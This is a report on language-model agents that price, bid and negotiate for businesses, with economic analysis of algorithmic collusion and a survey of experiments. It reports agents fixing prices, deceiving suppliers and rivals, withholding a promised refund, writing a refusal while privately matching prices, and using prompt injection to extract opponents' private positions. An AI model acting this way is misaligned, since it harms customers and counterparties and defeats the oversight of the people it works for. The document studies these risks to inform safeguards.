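# Deploying language-model agents that compete or bargain for a business: risks, safeguards and monitoring

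## Agents that price, bid and negotiate for a business

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on a task over many steps with little human input. It uses tools to take actions such as sending email, changing a price or making a payment. Businesses have begun to use these agents for commercial work. Adoption is most advanced in procurement, which means buying what a firm needs to operate, but retailers also use agents to update prices, and consumers can now use one to shop. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. The counterparty is the other side of a deal, whether a supplier, a customer or an agent working for one of them. A rival is a firm that sells to or buys from the same market as the principal, or that firm's agent.

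When an agent does commercial work, someone else may gain from its mistakes, which is rarely true of other tasks people give AI, such as writing a summary. If a buying agent overpays, the seller keeps the difference, and a seller who notices has a strong incentive to make it happen again.

### The parts of an agent

In early 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, let a model run a tiny but real shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's account of the experiment shows the usual parts of an agent at work. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, partnered with Anthropic on the experiment and restocked the fridge.

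The model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. A language model by itself only produces text, so software around it turned some of that text into actions and fed the results back for the next step. A system prompt, the standing instructions a firm gives a model before it starts work, described the job. The agent could search the web, set checkout prices, and use email to contact wholesalers and request restocking. The emails stayed within the experiment, with Andon Labs playing the wholesaler. Customers wrote to the agent on Slack, an office messaging service. The agent kept notes on balances and expected cash flow because the shop's full history would have exceeded the amount of text the model could take in at once.

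The shop lost money, and several of these parts contributed. Staff persuaded the agent over Slack to give them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for other metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and nothing in the software stopped it from selling them at a loss. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent said it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days. Anthropic blamed missing tools for many of the mistakes, and suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree to requests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is now several generations old, so the episode shows where a business agent can fail but is weaker evidence of how often a current one would.

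A firm chooses how much an agent may do alone separately from how it builds the agent. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, divides autonomy into four levels. At the first level, the agent only advises and people take every action. At the second, it carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At the third, it handles a broad range of transactions under a policy that people review periodically. At the fourth, people set goals and constraints but do not review individual transactions.

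### From instruction to signed order

Suppose a small retailer wants a first batch of steel water bottles. The Chinese marketplace Alibaba.com released the Accio Sourcing Toolkit in July 2026. According to the description Alibaba gave Digital Commerce 360 (2026), the toolkit would handle the purchase roughly as follows.

The retailer enters the specifications, a target price and a lead time. The agent finds matching suppliers and writes to several at once through the marketplace's messaging system, or by email if the retailer has authorised that. As replies come in, it compares the offers, follows up on missing details across time zones and negotiates within the limits the retailer has set. Besides price, it can bargain over sample costs, minimum quantities, production time and shipping, and it can use the best offer from one supplier to seek better terms from the others. If the retailer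 decides on a different lid, the agent can update all the open conversations at once.

The agent then stops, and the retailer must approve the price, the commercial terms and the purchase order before an order goes to the supplier. Payment needs its own explicit confirmation. A person therefore sees a bad price before it costs the retailer anything. But the agent has already sent its messages by then, so withholding approval can't undo the disclosure if it revealed the most the retailer would pay, or retract a competing quote it invented.

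Large companies can start the process earlier and remove the human at the end. *Indirect procurement Run autonomously*, a product page from Pactum, a leading vendor of negotiation software, describes a process that begins when an employee asks for something in plain words. Software then checks the request against company policy, looks for suppliers, negotiates and places the order. Pactum says one negotiation for the manufacturer Honeywell saved $65,000 without a buyer's involvement.

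### Rivals, counterparties and teammates

An agent that sets prices mostly watches what rivals charge, changes its own price, and watches what they do next. It may never communicate with them. Bidding for a contract or in an auction is similar in that each firm's result depends on what the others offer. Rivals want each other's customers, but they share an interest in high prices.

Parties bargain by exchanging messages. Each has a reservation price, the worst price it would still accept, and normally keeps it secret. If a buyer would pay up to $10 for a bottle and the seller would accept as little as $7, the $3 difference is the surplus, which the negotiation divides between them. Both sides lose if they fail to agree, but each wants as much of the surplus as it can get.

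Many real markets mix bargaining and competition. A wholesaler bargains with a shop while competing with other wholesalers for the shop's business. The water-bottle agent deliberately creates this situation when it uses one supplier's quote to negotiate with another. Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment described in Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026), was a small market of this kind with agents on every side. Agents representing 69 employees posted listings on Slack, haggled and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, with no human stepping in during the talks.

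Agents that compete or bargain across firms are unlike a team of agents inside one firm, although vendors often sell both under the same name. Pactum's product consists of six "digital workers" that follow one rulebook. Alibaba's Accio Work lets a business assign roles to specialised agents that then collaborate, according to Alibaba International's *Alibaba's Accio Work Now Powers 230,000 Online Stores Globally* (2026). Because such agents share a principal, they can tell each other everything, and somebody in the firm can inspect them all and fix the fault when they work at cross purposes. Agents with different principals have no common supervisor, and any fact they disclose may cost their own side money. If agents of competing retailers settle on a single price for a bottle, they have formed a cartel, even though two agents of one retailer would be doing their job by agreeing on that price.

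### What firms use in 2025 and 2026

Walmart's use of Pactum's negotiation software is the best-documented case. The programme began at the end of 2021, and Walmart reached deals with about 68% of the suppliers it approached, according to Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, a Czech account of a Bloomberg story. CWI's *Negotiating with a robot* explains that the software negotiated with human salespeople over goods Walmart uses but does not sell, such as shopping carts. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports Pactum's claims of 3% average savings and talks with 2,000 suppliers at once. All these figures come from Walmart and Pactum. They probably describe an older kind of chatbot than the one Walmart runs today, because the programme began a year before ChatGPT appeared.

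Walmart's system has since grown in scope. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes it as settling replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes the current product as language-model agents that reach thousands of suppliers. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, July 2026) lists Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms operator Vodafone as firms whose AI negotiators produce binding contracts at scale. All three use these systems routinely, but the degree of autonomy varies. At Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement, and Revilla and Saenz class Vodafone's system as semi-autonomous as well.

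Pactum reports more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations for Honeywell. Vertice (2026) claims that Ana, its agent for negotiating software subscriptions, has handled more than 4,000 live negotiations with average savings of 18%. Customers can let Ana run alone or review each round. Two younger companies, Duvo.ai and Gain, involve people more. Duvo.ai works out what a product should cost a retailer and answers the supplier's price proposals, but calls in a human when the supplier gets angry or rejects too many offers. Gain, which supplies an agent named Natalie, advises clients to keep a human in the loop throughout. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), which draws on interviews with both companies, notes that some companies in this field are still at an early stage with American retailers.

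Surveys suggest that the well-known cases are unusual. Foundry, a research firm, surveyed 240 senior procurement leaders at large enterprises in January and February 2026. *Most Procurement AI Investments Are Stalling* (Jain, 2026) reports that 82% were open to agents negotiating purchases for them and 6% already had agents doing so. Zycus, the procurement software company that sponsored the survey, also puts the share at full autonomy at 9%, but the study describes that figure as an aspirational upper bound. Regular use seems to lag behind interest among small firms too. Alibaba said in April 2026 that more than 230,000 businesses had deployed its agent teams, yet a survey it ran with Small Business Britain, cited in etailment's *Alibaba.com Accio* (2026), found that only 5% of small and medium-sized British firms used agentic AI regularly. Deploying an agent once is easy, particularly since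 Alibaba began offering its sourcing agent free to small European businesses in November.

Agents' use in pricing is harder to detect than their use in procurement, because a shelf price does not reveal how it was set. Modern Retail reports that Relex Solutions, which supplies software to the grocers Whole Foods and Sprouts, uses agents to automate price updates, promotions and other merchandising work. The article does not specify how much freedom the agents have in setting prices or whether they respond to competitors.

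Consumers' agents are newer, and they matter to businesses because businesses may have to deal with them as counterparties. Muse, a shopping agent that Meta launched in September 2026, has passed 10 million downloads, by an estimate in The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. A columnist in The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* says Muse also offered to phone an internet provider and ask for a lower bill. Sellers disagree about whether to allow such agents. Amazon blocks Muse and other outside shopping agents. Walmart announced on October 21 that customers could register an agent and either approve each purchase or set a spending limit of, for example, $50 or $200. An analyst quoted in CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* called the whole process "experimental".

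Trade in which both sides use agents is further off. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) describes buyer and supplier agents settling payment terms between themselves as something that may eventually happen. The payment systems are also new. Mao and colleagues rated the Machine Payments Protocol, by the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, as the most mature of the protocols for payments between agents in early 2026; several of the others were drafts or proposals. Most experiments on competing agents therefore study a situation that few firms are in yet.

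### What goes wrong, and who pays

Four kinds of failure recur in those experiments.

- **Collusion:** the pricing agents of rival firms keep prices above the level that competition would produce, with or without an agreement in messages.
- **Misconduct:** a firm's own agent, under instructions to make money, deceives counterparties, breaks agreements or sabotages rivals.
- **Poor bargains:** an agent settles for worse terms than it could have had, or signs a contract that loses money, as the weakest models in Liang and Xu's simulated supply negotiations often did.
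- **Exploitation:** an outsider manipulates the agent, for instance by prompt injection, which means planting text that a model mistakes for instructions.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. PYMNTS reports that one high-scoring entry used prompt injection to make its opponents reveal their private positions.

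Simulated failure rates should be applied to real businesses with care. Liang and Xu deliberately tested models without the controls that real procurement departments use, such as approval rules, cost-checking databases and human sign-off. A firm with good controls should have fewer failures than the simulation found, but a firm that switches them off to save time may have a failure rate closer to the simulated one.

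The cost of each failure falls on different people:

| Failure | Who loses | Who gains, at least at first |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Customers, who pay more; suppliers, if the colluding firms are buyers | The firm and its rivals |
| Misconduct | The counterparty or rival that the agent wronged | The firm |
| Poor bargains | The firm; sometimes both sides, when a good deal falls through | Usually the counterparty |
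| Exploitation | The firm, and anyone whose data the agent leaks | The outsider |

A firm will check for poor bargains and exploitation of its agent without being told to, because both cause losses that appear in its accounts. Collusion and misconduct are harder to notice because they can improve the firm's results. On a sales dashboard, a pricing agent that has drifted into collusion looks the same as one that is working properly. Similarly, an average saving of 3% or 18% does not show whether the agent bargained well or lied to suppliers about competing quotes. Consumers are in the weakest position, since they take no part in negotiations between firms and rarely learn how a price was set. Because the profit motive does little to prevent these harms, the pressure has to come largely from the law, from customers and suppliers who find out, or from managers who decide in advance what they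 will not let an agent do.

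## How pricing agents end up above the competitive price

Sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to or even communicating. Economists explained why long before language models were used to set prices. Each seller compares what it would gain by undercutting its rival now with what it would lose once the rival cuts its price in response. An example with two sellers and invented numbers can show how this comparison works.

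### A worked example

Suppose two shops sell similar but not identical water bottles, and each bottle costs a shop $10. If a shop charges p and its rival charges r, the shop sells this many bottles a week:

q = 100 − 2p + r

A shop loses two sales for every dollar it adds to its own price and gains one for every dollar its rival adds. Its weekly profit is (p − 10) × q, where p is its price in dollars, 10 is its cost per unit, and q is the number of units it sells that week.

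The competitive price is the price at which neither shop gains by changing its own price alone. Economists call this the one-shot Nash equilibrium because self-interested sellers would end up there if they met only once. If the rival charges r, a shop earns the most by charging p = (120 + r) / 4. If both shops do this, they settle at $40, and each sells 60 bottles and earns $1,800.

Someone who owned both shops would charge more. When both shops charge the same price p, each sells 100 − p bottles, and profit is highest at $55, the joint monopoly price. At that price each shop sells only 45 bottles but makes a profit of $2,025.

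At $55, however, each shop is tempted to undercut. The best reply to a rival at $55 is $43.75, which brings in $2,278 that week, $253 more than keeping the price at $55. If the rival responds by going back to $40 for good, the shop that undercut earns $1,800 a week instead of $2,025, a loss of $225 in every later week. If the shop values a dollar of next week's profit at d dollars today, those later losses are worth $225 × d / (1 − d) today, which exceeds the $253 gain when d is above about 0.53. Most businesses value next week's profit more highly than that, so the high price can last.

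The weight also depends on how quickly the rival reacts. If the rival's software matches a price cut within an hour, the "next period" begins by then and d is very close to 1. Fast software can therefore make undercutting less attractive even if it is not especially sophisticated.

Two shops are colluding tacitly if they keep their prices above $40 because each expects the other to react. If they message each other and agree to charge $55, divide up the customers or hold back supply, the collusion is explicit. Customers pay $55 in both cases, but competition law in most countries targets agreements and largely does not prohibit tacit collusion.

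Researchers often measure the result with a collusion index, which is the sellers' extra profit as a share of the extra profit a joint monopoly would earn. Here it is (profit − 1,800) / 225. If both shops charge $47.50, each earns about $1,969 and the index is 0.75, although the price has risen only halfway from $40 to $55. The index needs to be read alongside the price because it can mislead when prices rise above the joint-monopoly price of $55. At $70 each shop earns $1,800 again, so the index is 0, as under competition, while customers pay $30 more per bottle.

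Many prices above $40 would hold if both shops expected them to, but two shops that never talk have no obvious way to pick the same one. So many economists doubted that tacit collusion would be common.

### Two agents that see only prices and sales

The first evidence from software came from Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning sellers could arrive at high prices on their own. The training was too long and expensive to be practical for most firms, but a language model comes already trained.

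Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used Calvano's simulated market and gave each of its two firms a GPT-4 agent. In each of a run's 300 periods, the agent saw its unit cost, both firms' prices over the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program, and the two agents could not message each other. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

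The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the other reminded it that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, which was 1.47 in this market. With the reminder about undercutting, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, and the reported profits correspond to a collusion index of about 0.55. With the profitability version, prices were higher, in some runs above the joint monopoly price of 1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The reminder gave GPT-4 no new information, since it answered correctly when asked whether lower prices sell more. A manager could easily have written either version without thinking about competition.

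The agents may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. In their notes, 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war were about avoiding one. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes affected prices. They rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes and had it set the price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered it by 0.038, so deleting the other notes can't fully explain the rise. One sentence in one period moved the price by less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels. Trying to avoid price wars seems to be a cause of the high prices, but probably not the only one.

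The agents punished price cuts, but much more mildly than the shops in the worked example. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, a 10-cent cut by one firm was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next period. Under the instructions that mentioned undercutting, the second firm's cut was about a fifth as large.

GPT-4 is now an old model, so the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, and the index comes to about 0.43. GPT-5.2 colluded less profitably than GPT-4 but still priced well above the competitive level.

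The same team also tested the agents in an auction where two bidders valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Competing bidders should push each other up to the item's full value. The agents showed the same collusive tendency as in the pricing game, which in an auction hurts the seller.

Rivals can also avoid competition by dividing the market between them. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two firms run by language models decide how much of two goods to produce over 50 rounds, with the price of each good depending on total supply. Each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. The researchers tested six models, pairing each with a copy of itself, and did not let the firms exchange messages.

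In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm stopped making the good that cost it more, and neither resumed, although doing so would have been profitable in the short run. Competing firms with these costs would also specialise somewhat, each supplying about 64% of the good it makes more cheaply, but here each ended up supplying 100%. Consumers got about 73% of the benefit they would have had under competition, close to the 67% they would have had under two monopolies. Agents also divided the goods when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50. The result varied by model. Many of the six models divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to harm consumers.

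### What the agent is shown

The data a firm gives its pricing agent may matter as much as the instructions. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) started with agents much like those of Fish and colleagues, which read the raw record of recent prices and set a new price every period. These agents priced at about the monopoly level whether they could name any price, had to pick from a list of 21, or gave a probability for each price on the list.

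Hiding the rival's price from the agents roughly halved the price increase, and so did giving them a summary instead of the raw record. A version that made both changes, used probabilities and had the agents decide only every 50 periods reached 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. There were five runs of each version and the results varied a good deal, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their sizes.

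Bichler and colleagues found a similar contrast in a more competitive market, where every customer buys from the cheapest seller and competition should drive the price almost down to cost. Consumers got only 15% of the gains from trade when the two agents had the raw record, compared with 95% when the agents worked from summaries of their own results.

An agent that can't see its rivals' prices can still price above the competitive level. In one run, only one of the two agents lacked that information. It inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, because the other agent kept returning to a high price that it could undercut without charging a low price itself. The market price averaged 0.26 late in the run, above the competitive range, which ended at about 0.13. The average was 0.36 in a run where both agents saw everything.

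### When sellers can talk

Sellers that can message each other can choose a price together, so they avoid the difficulty of tacit collusion, which is coordinating without communicating. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo et al., 2025) simulated a metals exchange in which both buyers and sellers post offers. Five selling agents valued each lot at $80 and five buying agents at $100, which put the competitive price at $90. The sellers could message each other in ten of the 20 sessions, which ran for 30 rounds each. The instructions did not suggest a use for the messages.

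The sellers used the messages to coordinate. They asked for higher prices, and their asking prices moved closer together as the session went on. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. But total seller profit was lower with messages, about $451 compared with $613, so the sellers must have held out for good prices and missed sales. The margins of error overlap for both trade price and profit, so the experiment is better evidence that the sellers tried to collude than that they succeeded.

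Pressure from management had a clearer effect on prices than messages did. Agrawal and colleagues added a note from a fictional chief executive threatening to decommission sellers that did not keep healthy margins. The average trade price rose to $96.26, well outside the margin of error for sessions without the note, but profit again did not rise. A firm that puts such a threat in a system prompt may get an agent that colludes more and makes fewer sales.

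More recent agents have agreed on prices quickly. In pricing games reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niche. Andon Labs also saw models use messages to collude in its simulated vending-machine business.

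Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board, and Anthropic counts this as collusion too. This evidence is weaker because Anthropic doesn't report price levels or the number of runs, and sellers with equal costs and similar goods would also match prices if they were competing fiercely. Matching prices are evidence of collusion only if they are clearly above the competitive level.

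### Agents that think alike

Copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have a huge range of options. Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a joint programming project, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When asked to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

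This habit helps explain how sellers that don't communicate could reach the same price. If two shops use the same model and see similar data, each can arrive at the other's price by following the model's default behavior. Opening prices give direct evidence of this habit. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) recorded the first prices set by 220 Gemini sellers and 220 Claude sellers, before any of them had seen any history. All the Gemini sellers chose 3.00, and all the Claude sellers chose 2.50.

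Thinking alike does not always help the agents. In a repeated game where players do best by cooperating but can gain by betraying each other, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which reduced everyone's reward. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

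Something similar could happen to firms that buy agents built on the same model. Their agents might, for example, all turn to the same cheap supplier on the same morning. Nobody has shown this in a live market. Agents from different firms would have different instructions and data, and Anthropic expects them to vary more than its test agents did.

### Would it survive in a real market?

Most of these results come from two copies of one model in a small, stable market. Real markets often have more sellers, who may use different models, and nobody knows the demand formula. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a 2026 position paper that argues the danger is serious, raises this objection and replies that simple simulations probably understate collusion. It notes that real competitors meet repeatedly for years and can learn each other's seasonal patterns,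 both of which have helped human cartels. That is a fair point about a stable local market, but it is less convincing where new sellers keep arriving or products change every few months.

Lee's experiment directly tests two parts of the objection because it has four sellers and mixes their models. The models were the cheapest from each of four developers in September 2026: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Reasoning was off or at its minimum, and the sellers could not communicate. Lee ran each of the 11 line-ups 20 times for 200 periods and measured the last 50 periods of each run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the joint monopoly price was 2.05.

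| Sellers | Mean collusion index | Mean price | Runs near monopoly profit (of 20) | Runs in which prices settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 6 | 1 |
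| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 4 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 3 | 5 |

Claude and Gemini agents clearly kept prices above the competitive level even with four sellers in the market. The index can be misleading without the average price, because the GPT market has the lowest index in the table but the highest average price. The GPT sellers' prices drifted far above the monopoly level and drove customers away, so their low index did not come from competition.

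Mixing models did not reliably protect customers either. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Which models are combined seems to matter more. Gemini starts with a high price and stops cutting it after about 30 periods, so markets with two Gemini sellers tend to settle at high prices. The market with one seller of each model came closest to the competitive price, and half of its runs ended near the competitive outcome. The effects of individual pairings are less certain, because none remains statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

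The sellers that kept the price up earned less than the rivals that undercut them. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent gap shifted more than a quarter of the possible collusive gain from each Gemini seller to each DeepSeek seller. A firm whose agent holds a high price may therefore help its rivals more than itself.

Lee's data also fit the theory poorly. In the worked example, the high price survives because both shops expect undercutting to be punished. But after the first 30 periods in Lee's data, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. With three rivals at the monopoly price, a seller that dropped to 1.50 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at their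 opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half of the competitive profit. Many of these agents seem to stop looking for a better price once they find one that appears stable. Customers pay too much whatever the reason, but prices kept high by inertia may collapse when a more aggressive seller arrives.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found more signs of such fragility. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before it answers, and varied one feature of the market at a time:

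| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The worked example also explains the effect of unequal patience. A shop with d = 0.4 values its future losses at $150, so it takes the $253, and its rival then has no reason to stay at $55. But the prompt has to be specific to have this effect. Keppo and colleagues gave each agent a definite time horizon, and two short-sighted agents priced competitively. Fish and colleagues told their agents only that earlier profit was preferable to later profit, and prices hardly changed.

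The number of sellers affected prices in this experiment, but not steadily in one direction. Three agents took longer than two to coordinate and ended up with higher prices. This may be partly because extra sellers lower the competitive price and raise the joint monopoly price, as they do in Lee's market, which leaves a wider gap between the two. With five sellers, lasting collusion did not appear within the experiment. Lee's Claude and Gemini sellers did much better with four than Keppo's DeepSeek agents, so no single number of competitors is safe for every model. Bichler and colleagues' single runs are consistent with this. Four identical agents held the highest allowed price from period 74 onward, while three-seller markets that mixed agents with different data fell to roughly the competitive level.

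The objection is weakest on unknown demand. Fish, Keppo and Lee all withheld the demand formula, and their agents still found high prices. Fish and colleagues also added small random shocks to demand and, in a separate test, made one firm's product better than the other's. Prices stayed above the competitive level in both cases. But in these experiments costs stay fixed, no new seller enters, and demand never shifts permanently. An agent that settles on a price within 30 periods might do much worse if the market has changed by the fortieth.

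### Evidence from German petrol stations

Some airlines and online marketplaces have begun to use generative AI for pricing, but so recently that researchers have no public data on how it affects competition. The best field evidence is about older pricing software that did not use language models. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017 and stations' prices are public.

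The researchers could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures, such as the number of price changes a day and the speed of reaction to competitors, shifted within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test. Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers used adoption across a station's whole brand to help isolate the software's effect.

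*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that adopting the software raised margins by about 15% overall. Stations with no local competitor saw no such gain, which suggests that the software worked by softening competition and not just by setting better prices. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted the software, by almost 40%. An earlier draft by Assad put the overall effect at 9% and the effect in two-station markets where both adopted at 28%, so the size of the effects depends on the analysis.

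The stations' behaviour also fits the worked example better than the behaviour of Lee's agents does. Where all stations had adopted, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Such a quick response removes most of the gain from undercutting.

Collusion is unusually easy in petrol retail because the product is nearly identical everywhere and rivals can see each other's prices immediately. A firm that sells through private quotes should expect a weaker effect. The study also could not establish whether neighbouring stations had bought the same software, so its results don't show how much a mix of vendors would help.

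## Deception, broken agreements and sabotage by profit-seeking agents

Most of the agents in the pricing experiments could do little except set a price. An agent that runs a whole business can also lie to suppliers, break promises to rivals and refuse refunds to customers. The most detailed record of this behavior comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, the company that restocked the fridge in Anthropic's office shop.

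### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which a model receives $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, and moves deliveries from a storage space to the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the game ends early if the model fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

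Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal and then substitute a worse one, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers can write at any time to demand a refund. Under the system prompt, the model's goal is to maximise its profits, and only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. Every refund therefore lowers the model's score, which includes no credit for honesty.

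Vending-Bench Arena adds rivals by having several models run vending machines at the same location, each trying to increase its own balance. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. In the July 2026 round, according to Inc. Russia, the models knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. They could also complain to a management inbox, where complaints were always accepted but never led to any action. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes part of the Arena's system prompt, which threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown.

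An agent in the Arena therefore has strong reasons to cheat, and nobody stops it. In the metals exchange that Agrawal and colleagues simulated, a similar threat from a fictional chief executive was enough to raise prices. A firm that sets a gentler goal and answers complaints should expect less misconduct than the Arena produces, so the Arena is better evidence of which kinds of misconduct a model is capable of than of how often it will occur.

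### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drew wide attention to the Arena in February 2026. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. Futurism adds that it deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock. The model also agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar but then didn't pay, on the grounds that "every dollar matters".

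Andon Labs saw similar deception, and attempts to gain power over others, in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors and still took part in price cartels, though less than they did. The company could find no deception of the earlier kind in Opus 4.8.

Claude Fable 5 partly reversed that improvement in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which it faced Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 initiated every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, though these are small samples. Part of the gap may come from Fable 5 writing more, since it sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8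 did, but its rate of emails about coordination was still more than double after allowing for that.

The models write out their reasoning before they act, so Andon Labs could compare Fable 5's reasoning with its actions. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation", but later considered offering a rival a pricing agreement, reasoning that the deal could pass as "market stabilization". It also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it, so it could control the competitor's supply.

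On another occasion, Fable 5 instead refused in writing to join a cartel, but NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that it was privately planning to match its competitors' prices anyway. Matching a rival's public price is generally lawful, but the example suggests that reading emails is an unreliable way to catch collusion, since these emails would have shown the model refusing to collude.

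Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided acts that are easy to detect and tolerated those that are harder to prove, such as a soft lie to a supplier. The model may also have refused because insurance fraud is a more familiar crime than a price pact between vending-machine businesses. Andon Labs itself warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

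### Broken price pacts in July

In the July round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Inc. Russia, the first price pact began when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost the sellers $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched that price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

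Two sellers broke the pact within about a day, but customers saved only a cent, and both sellers were still charging 64 cents more than a bottle cost them. A cartel whose members cheat each other can still hurt buyers, at least until the cheating turns into a price war.

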